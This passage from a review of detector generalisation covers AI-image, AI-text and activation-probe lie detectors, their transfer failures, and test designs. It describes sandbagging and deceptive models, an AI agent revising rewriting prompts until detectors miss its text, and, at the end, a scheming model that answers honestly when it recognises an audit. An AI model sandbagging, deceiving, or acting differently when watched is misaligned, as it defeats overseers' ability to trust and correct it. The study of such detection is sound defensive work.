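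The controls suggest that the descriptions contained useful information. Detection was much worse on both kinds of lie when it used the 19 directions along which the activations varied most, and also when it used only the 81 directions that the language model had not chosen.

Finding the directions that carry the signal isn't enough to make a probe transfer. Yoo and Skapars identified the directions that mattered most to a probe trained on sandbagging, then fitted a new probe to role-play data using only those directions. The new probe ranked sandbagging worse than chance. A direction can be informative about both kinds of lie but with opposite signs, like feature 1 for generators A and C in the worked example.

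Even without labelled examples of the new lies, the set-up benefited from knowing which layer had transferred best in an earlier study.

Some failures require a different probe design. Kramár and colleagues had to change how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens before the probe could detect attack requests in very long prompts.

### More generators, or harder fakes

Community Forensics trains a detector on images from many generators. The detector was the best of the 23 downloadable image detectors in the test described earlier, but its accuracy averaged only 75 percent. Training on more generators also makes tests on unseen generators harder to interpret, because a supposedly new generator is more likely to be closely related to one in the training data.

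Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that such collections cover only a small part of what generators can produce, since developers mostly use fixed prompts and default settings. Their method, PROBE, searches a single generator for images that the current detector misses:

1. Add a small set of adjustable weights to the generator.
2. Train those weights so that the detector scores the generator's images as genuine. A penalty keeps each image close to the one the original generator would have made.
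3. Fine-tune the detector on genuine photos, ordinary fakes and these harder fakes.

If the search weakens the trace that the detector relies on most, the detector has to find others in step 3. In the worked example, this would mean shrinking feature 1 so that feature 2 counts for more. Cao and colleagues show that the harder fakes help, but this explanation is only a plausible guess.

One round raised average balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks by 14.6 points for a detector built on ResNet-50, an older image network. The second and third rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7 points, perhaps because they mostly found similar images. One round added 6.5 points for a DINOv2 detector trained on reconstructed photos.

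Most of the test generators were new to these detectors, but the ResNet detector was trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also made some of the images in GenImage, one of the seven benchmarks. The search also covers only images that one version of Stable Diffusion can be adjusted to make, so it may miss the traces of a very different generator.

### A separate probe for each kind of lie

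Natarajan and colleagues tried specialisation instead of a universal probe. They had a language model write pairs of instructions that contrast honesty with 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment. It also wrote other pairs that expressed the general contrast in different words. They trained a probe on each pair and tested it on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
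|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on 150 labelled examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 | 0.108 |

An operator who chooses a probe before using it could get roughly the smaller gain. Even that figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers kept the 150 examples out of the final test but took them from three of the ten datasets.

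The larger gain requires choosing the probe after seeing the test results. The highest of many scores is also likely to be inflated by chance. If all 16 specialised probes were equally good, and their measured AUROCs differed only through independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would still be about 0.05 above the average.

Luck doesn't fully explain the results, because when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. But an operator can't choose a probe this way without labelled examples of the new lies. With enough examples, training a new probe would work much better, since probes trained on a dataset's own examples had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

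Without labels, an operator would have to know which kind of lie to expect and which probe suits it. The researchers tested whether the probe trained for each kind of deception was the right choice, using synthetic examples of that kind. It beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8. The test was also fairly easy, because the model had been told to deceive in exactly the way being tested.

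Running all the probes at once would avoid the choice but cause more false alarms. If each of 16 probes wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, and their errors were independent, about 15 percent of honest answers would set off at least one. The real figure would be lower, because many of the probes give similar scores. A joint probe like the one Ying and colleagues trained avoids this problem, but training it requires examples of every kind of lie in advance.

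### Adapting to the texts that arrive

Any detector that stays fixed after release will eventually be used on text from a model its developers didn't have. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested the detector Pangram shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models but flagged only 34 percent of scientific abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4. It did much better after an update in May. Pangram's own test had found a detection rate of 99.5 percent, and the prompts or text lengths used may explain the difference.

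The researchers propose *test-time adaptation*, which retrains a detector on the unlabelled texts it has to judge. Suppose a journal has an archive of abstracts that it knows are human and receives a batch that mixes human and AI writing. If the human abstracts in the batch resemble those in the archive, no classifier can separate the two groups. Anything that a classifier *can* separate from the archive is therefore probably AI writing. In its ideal form, the method chooses the detector f that solves

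minimise P(f labels a text from the batch human), while f labels every text from the archive human

In practice, Ren and colleagues used an algorithm that alternates between estimating how much of the batch resembles the archive and retraining the classifier.

The tests mostly used single sentences from scientific abstracts. An ordinary classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55 percent of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The adapted classifiers did about as well as ones trained on labelled text from the new model, and sometimes better.

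The adapted detectors also held up against deliberate evasion. An AI agent repeatedly revised a rewriting prompt until an existing detector missed the results. One prompt cut Pangram's detection rate from 96 to 27 percent. An adapted detector caught 93 percent, though it judged sentences and Pangram judged whole abstracts. Retraining an ordinary classifier on the earlier attacks made new attacks harder for the agent to find but didn't stop them. In the third round, the retrained classifier caught 49 percent of the AI sentences, compared with 99 percent for the adapted classifier.

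The adapted classifier's balanced accuracy in that round was 94.4 percent, so it wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the human sentences. That error rate is far too high for accusing individual authors, though it may be tolerable for estimating how common AI writing is.

The method depends on several assumptions about the incoming texts:

- **Enough similar AI texts:** The batch must contain a reasonable number of texts from the new model, and they must have features in common.
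- **A detectable difference:** If human and AI texts have the same distribution, no amount of adaptation helps.
- **A suitable archive:** The human texts in the batch must resemble the archive. If researchers in a new field start submitting abstracts, the classifier could mistake the new subject for AI writing.

Human writing also changes over time. In a simulation, an ordinary classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 86 percent of human sentences from that year but only 73 percent of those from 2020. Ren and colleagues instead used known AI text as the reference. Their classifier kept recognising about 90 percent of human sentences but became worse at detecting AI text. A user therefore has to decide whether human or AI writing has changed less, and both may have changed.

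The training data in these tests included unlabelled text from the new model, so the generator was not strictly unseen. That is a fair advantage, since an operator would have the same text, but the results apply only once the operator has received enough of it.

### Which remedies have a trial in all three fields

The table lists the main examples. A dash marks a remedy that none of these studies tried in that field.

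| Remedy | Images and video | AI text | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training examples | B-Free, DDA, GenD | AI rewrites of human texts | Identical statements after different instructions |
| Limits on what the detector learns | Frozen CLIP, GenD | Binoculars | Selected directions |
| Wider coverage | Community Forensics, PROBE | Classifier trained on eight models | Varied styles, mixed kinds of lie |
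| Specialised detectors | Two combined detectors | – | Probes for 16 kinds of deception |
| Adaptation to unlabelled items | – | Test-time adaptation | – |

The first three remedies have at least rough parallels in every field, but matching and wider coverage have worked best on images. AI rewrites of human texts are already standard training data for text detectors, but the ordinary classifiers that Ren and colleagues trained on them still missed much of the text from other models. Binoculars is an extreme case of limited learning because it fits only a threshold, yet it missed nearly all the academic text from the newer models David tested.

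A classifier trained on one language model's output usually detects that model's text well, so specialised text detectors would be easy to build. The missing step is choosing the right classifier for a text of unknown origin. For images, Li and colleagues trained a network to combine two specialised detectors, but only for two known kinds of trace.

Test-time adaptation seems feasible for images because platforms receive them in large numbers. Adapting a lie detector this way would be much harder. A batch of conversations might contain very few lies, and a classifier could easily separate new conversations from old ones by subject. The method would also need a reference set of answers known to be honest.

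Kumar, Yoo and Skapars, and Natarajan and colleagues all tested remedies for probes on ordinary chat models, so their results don't show whether these remedies would help with models trained to lie. Earlier probes did much worse on such models.

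## Tests that reveal the failure before deployment

A transfer test gives false reassurance if the same shortcut appears in both the training and the test data. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one of three subjects (geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each) and tested them on its lies about the other two. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both new subjects.

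But every lie followed the same role-play instruction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the instruction would also have scored 1.0 on every subject. Nyoma acknowledges this and ran a second experiment with a different instruction, which told the model to play a bluffing game and make the user believe something false. When Nyoma trained the probes on one instruction and tested them on the other, the mean AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families.

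Both instructions still told the model to deceive, and the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. In a further test across model families, Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, but when a probe trained on Qwen was applied to Phi-3, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Only the honest prompts contained filler, which created a new difference between the classes, so it is unclear whether the change in length or the filler itself caused the reversal. A cleaner control would keep the role-play instruction and have the model answer truthfully.

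### Four ways to hold out data

The meaning of a test score depends on what researchers kept out of the training data. Each split in this table is usually harder than the one above it:

| Split | What is new in the test | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual items | Subjects, generators and file formats |
| By subject | Topics or people | Generators, or the instruction that produced the lies |
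| By generator | Generators | Close relatives of the test generators, including later versions |
| By release date | Generators newer than any in training | The source of the genuine items |

The order can change if one difference is much larger than another. For instance, a new subject hurt Xia and colleagues' text classifiers more than a new language model did.

A random split can put near-copies of a training item in the test set. The image collection described in *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) pairs each genuine photo with several generated images made from the same description. The researchers therefore keep each photo and its generated counterparts in the same split. They also put some generators in both the training and test sets so that users can compare a detector's performance on familiar and unfamiliar generators.

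Holding out a whole dataset can also leave close relatives in the training data. Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, combined four video detectors in several ways. The simplest were a plain average of their scores and a weighted average. The more complex ones were a router, which weights the detectors differently for each video, and a new classifier that uses the detectors' internal features. The table shows how many percentage points of AUROC the complex methods gained under three splits of 22 datasets:

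| Held out | Router, compared with plain average | Feature classifier, compared with weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | +0.36 | +3.71 |
| One dataset | +0.16 | +1.19 |
| A whole family of related datasets | −0.07 | +0.28 |

Datasets in the same family share people and genuine recordings. When Collins and colleagues held out whole families, neither gain was statistically significant. However, the 22 datasets form only 12 families, so the test could have missed a real gain of about 2 points from the feature classifier. Overlap is also easy to miss, and the researchers first treated one dataset as independent before discovering that it shared genuine videos with the Celeb-DF collections.

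A split by generator is unrealistic if researchers train on a 2024 model and test on one from 2019. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) orders 36 image generators by release date, from 2017 to 2024, and divides them into nine groups of four. Developers train a detector on all the groups up to some date, test it on the next group, then repeat this for each later date and average the scores. Pellegrini and colleagues report that detectors have trouble with a major change of architecture mainly when the first model to use it appears. The lowest score may therefore be more informative than the average.

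Some detectors still work well on the newest generators, but an average across all generators can hide which ones do. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduced a detector called FOX, which had a mean AUROC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. Two rivals were almost tied across all 33, with 0.916 for a retrained B-Free and 0.915 for DINO-MAC, but on the newest 14, B-Free had 0.888 and DINO-MAC 0.856. These averages imply that DINO-MAC did better on the older generators, at about 0.96 compared with 0.94 for B-Free. Given their release dates, the newest 14 can't have produced the images used to choose between versions of each detector, but they may have produced some of the training images.

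### Tuning on the held-out generator

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much it can matter if researchers choose a method's settings on the held-out source. One of their tests used handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the right answer, because its meaning changes between sources. They tried 20 settings for each training method and chose the best in three ways. The table shows the accuracy on new sources, where guessing would give 50 percent:

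| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM, a method meant to ignore misleading clues |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Items from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM seems to beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test source, but it has little or no advantage with the other two methods of choosing. A developer without labelled items from the new source would not have found the good settings for IRM. Avoiding the test source makes the test fair but doesn't guarantee a good choice, since the method in the second row led to settings that did worse than guessing.

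The effect was much smaller on most of the other datasets. Across all seven, choosing settings on the test source raised the average accuracy of ordinary training only from 67.0 to 68.9 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers who choose settings this way say so.

*Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discloses scores for two copies of an image detector saved during training. The copy that did best on Chameleon, a collection of difficult images, scored 71.3 percent there, while the copy saved as the best during training scored 68.0 percent. A reader who saw only the higher figure would take it for a result on unseen data, even though Chameleon was used to pick that copy. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 avoided this problem by using different speech generators for training, tuning and the final test.

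### Benchmarks that a general-purpose network can nearly solve

Even with a strict split, the fakes in a benchmark may be easy to find. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, checked this by comparing linear probes on general-purpose networks with the published scores of specialised detectors:

| Benchmark | Score | Best probe | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
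| AIGVDBench, generated video | AUROC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++, altered faces | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | Equal error rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The video probe was trained on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora, but beat eight of the ten specialised detectors. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to forgery.

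The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised detectors, because Pagon and colleagues report each network's result at the layer with the best test score. On altered faces, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.797 at layer 6 and 0.483 at layer 11. A developer who had to choose a layer before seeing the test scores might have done much worse.

The averages also combine very different results for individual generators. The video probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on Open-Sora and 0.63 on Wan. Generators tended to be easier to detect when their videos resembled the training fakes more than the genuine training videos, as measured in the network's features. Some of the supposedly new generators therefore add little to the test. Pagon and colleagues recommend running such a probe whenever someone builds a benchmark. A specialised detector would have to beat the probe on the hard generators, such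 as Wan, to show that it has learned more than the probe.

### Matching the formats

Another precaution is to give genuine and generated items the same format. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) re-saved generated images in WebP, the format of the genuine ones, and ran five public detectors on both versions. Their PR-AUC, a ranking score that also depends on how common fakes are, was at most 0.3 on either version. Re-saving changed it by no more than 0.07 and sometimes raised it, so the difference in format was not the main reason for the low scores.

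Matching the real and generated images in a training set doesn't ensure that a detector will work on other datasets. Gushchin and colleagues filtered real and generated images by the same rules, then retrained an existing detector, DIRE, on them. Its AUROC was 0.973 on their standard test set and 0.869 on a harder one that included commercial generators. On WildFake, a dataset from another group, retraining lowered DIRE's AUROC from 0.655 to 0.407.

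Matching also can't show whether a lie detector has learned to recognise a particular model. Researchers need controls like those of Lin and colleagues to test that.

### Perfect scores without a shared threshold

Researchers usually calculate AUROC separately for each dataset, which hides any shift in scores between datasets. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

| Dataset | Genuine items | Fakes | AUROC |
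|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses every fake in X and flags every genuine item in Y. No threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 75 percent on the two datasets together. An operator can't use a different threshold for each dataset without knowing which one an item resembles.

Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, propose a measure called Cross-AUC, which compares the genuine items of one dataset with the fakes of another. For K datasets,

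Cross-AUC = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σ AUROC(genuine items from i, fakes from j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

In the example, all genuine items from X score below the fakes from Y, so the AUROC is 1.0. All genuine items from Y score above the fakes from X, so the AUROC for that pairing is 0. Cross-AUC is the average of the two, 0.5.

The average can still hide a shift, because a shift that lowers the AUROC of one pairing usually raises that of the opposite pairing. With the Celeb-DF-v1 and DFDCP datasets, the detector Forensics Adapter had an AUROC of 0.980 on one pairing and 0.665 on the reverse. Luo and colleagues describe substantial drops under Cross-AUC, but for nine of their ten detectors, Cross-AUC was within about 0.01 of the ordinary average. The lowest AUROC for any pairing is more informative, and it ranged from 0.547 to 0.747.

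*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different measure, which combines the average AUROC with the distance between the score distributions of genuine and fake items. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

A detector's scores can shift between datasets even when it was trained on all of them. In *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on four face datasets and tested them on other images from the same four. The best existing detector, Effort, had an AUROC of 0.895 on all the test images combined. On Celeb-DF, it caught 99 percent of the fakes but recognised only 52 percent of the genuine images.

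The simplest test is to set the threshold on old data, keep it fixed, and report the misses and false alarms on each new source. Thakur and colleagues tested their art detector this way.

### How many items, and how many generators?

If a detector flags none of 3,000 genuine items, the test supports a false positive rate below roughly 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A detector with false positive rate p has a (1 − p)^3000 chance of flagging none, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The upper limit on the rate after such a result is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. David had about 330 human texts per genre for GPT-4.1, so flagging none in a genre would support only a rate below about 0.9 percent.

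This calculation assumes that the items are independent and resemble those the detector will be used on. Three thousand frames from ten videos wouldn't be independent. Whether a rate of 0.1 percent is low enough also depends on how rare fakes are.

The same arithmetic applies to generators. A detector that works on all five generators in a test could still fail on up to 45 percent of similar generators, since a detector with that failure rate would pass all five tests about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5). With 12 generators and no failures, the limit is 22 percent, and getting it below 5 percent takes 59 generators. These limits assume that the tested generators are a random sample of the ones that matter, which is doubtful for generators that don't exist yet.

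Testing more images per generator barely improves the estimate of a detector's average catch rate. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of fakes on average, but its rate varies between generators with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 images from each of five generators, the standard error of the measured average is about 9 points, and it is still about 9 with 10,000 images from each. Spreading the original 5,000 images over ten generators would lower it to about 6.

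In tests of lie detectors, the number of ways researchers got the model to lie matters more than the number of questions. *Rift* tested transfer with many facts but only two kinds of instruction.

### When to test again

Test results go out of date as generators change. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three image detectors and three general-purpose models on 10,866 AI-generated images that had circulated online between 2023 and 2025. The share of these images they detected fell over the period, while their false alarm rates stayed fairly stable.

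The drop can be large when the method of forgery changes. *PulseGuard* (2026) reran DeepFakesON-Phys, an older detector whose developers had reported an AUROC of 0.999 on face swaps. On newer videos of animated talking faces, its AUROC was 0.576 overall and ranged from 0.384 to 0.716 depending on the generator.

The release of a widely used generator is therefore a reason to repeat the tests. Other reasons are an update to the detector, a new source of genuine items and, for activation probes, any further training of the model. Testing on a fixed schedule is a useful backup, since operators won't hear about every change.

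### A test plan

The table lists tests in a practical order. Developers can run the first four on sources they already have by treating one source as new.

| Question | Test | Warning sign | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does detection transfer between known sources? | Transfer matrix, with related sources held out together | Any score near or below 0.5 away from the diagonal | Video, text, lies |
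| Does the detector recognise the source instead of the property? | Source-only control, such as honest answers from two models | It separates the two sets | Lies |
| Does it respond to format? | Matched format: same compression, size or prompt template for both classes | Scores change when only the format changes | Images, activation probes |
| Does one threshold work everywhere? | Fixed threshold, with errors reported for each source | Misses or false alarms jump on one source | Images, video, text, lies |
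| Does it work on the newest generator? | Items from generators released after all training and tuning data | A sharp drop on one of them, even if the average is good | Images, text |
| Does it work when its developers don't know the answers? | Blind audit, with both benign and deceptive models or both real and fake items | Missed positives, or confident false alarms | Video, speech, lies |
| Is the last result still valid? | Retest after any of the changes above | More misses than in the last test at the same threshold | Images, text |

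A detector's rank on one benchmark often poorly predicts its rank on another, so operators should include genuine items from their own setting in their tests. A blind audit with only a few models can reveal a serious problem, as the sandbagging audit did, but it can't show that the error rate is low.

### Failures that none of these tests would reveal

A split by release date shows how well a detector would have performed as generators changed in the past. But the next generator may leave none of the traces that earlier ones left, and no test on existing items can rule that out. Nakajima and Mizuno's text detectors, for example, failed on Muse-Glimmer after doing well on most earlier models. Developers also can't test a detector on a generator that its owners keep private.

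Some shortcuts may be present in every available collection. If nearly all genuine photos have passed through similar cameras and websites, a detector could rely on the traces these leave and still do well across the transfer matrix. Controls would reveal this only if someone thought to vary those traces.

The hardest failure to test for is a missed lie by a scheming model. Researchers can't include such lies in a transfer matrix without reliably labelled examples. Developers can usually collect labelled images or text from a new generator once it is released and measure what their detector missed, but they may be unable to do this for a scheming model's lies, even after release. A model that recognised an audit could also answer honestly throughout, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing.
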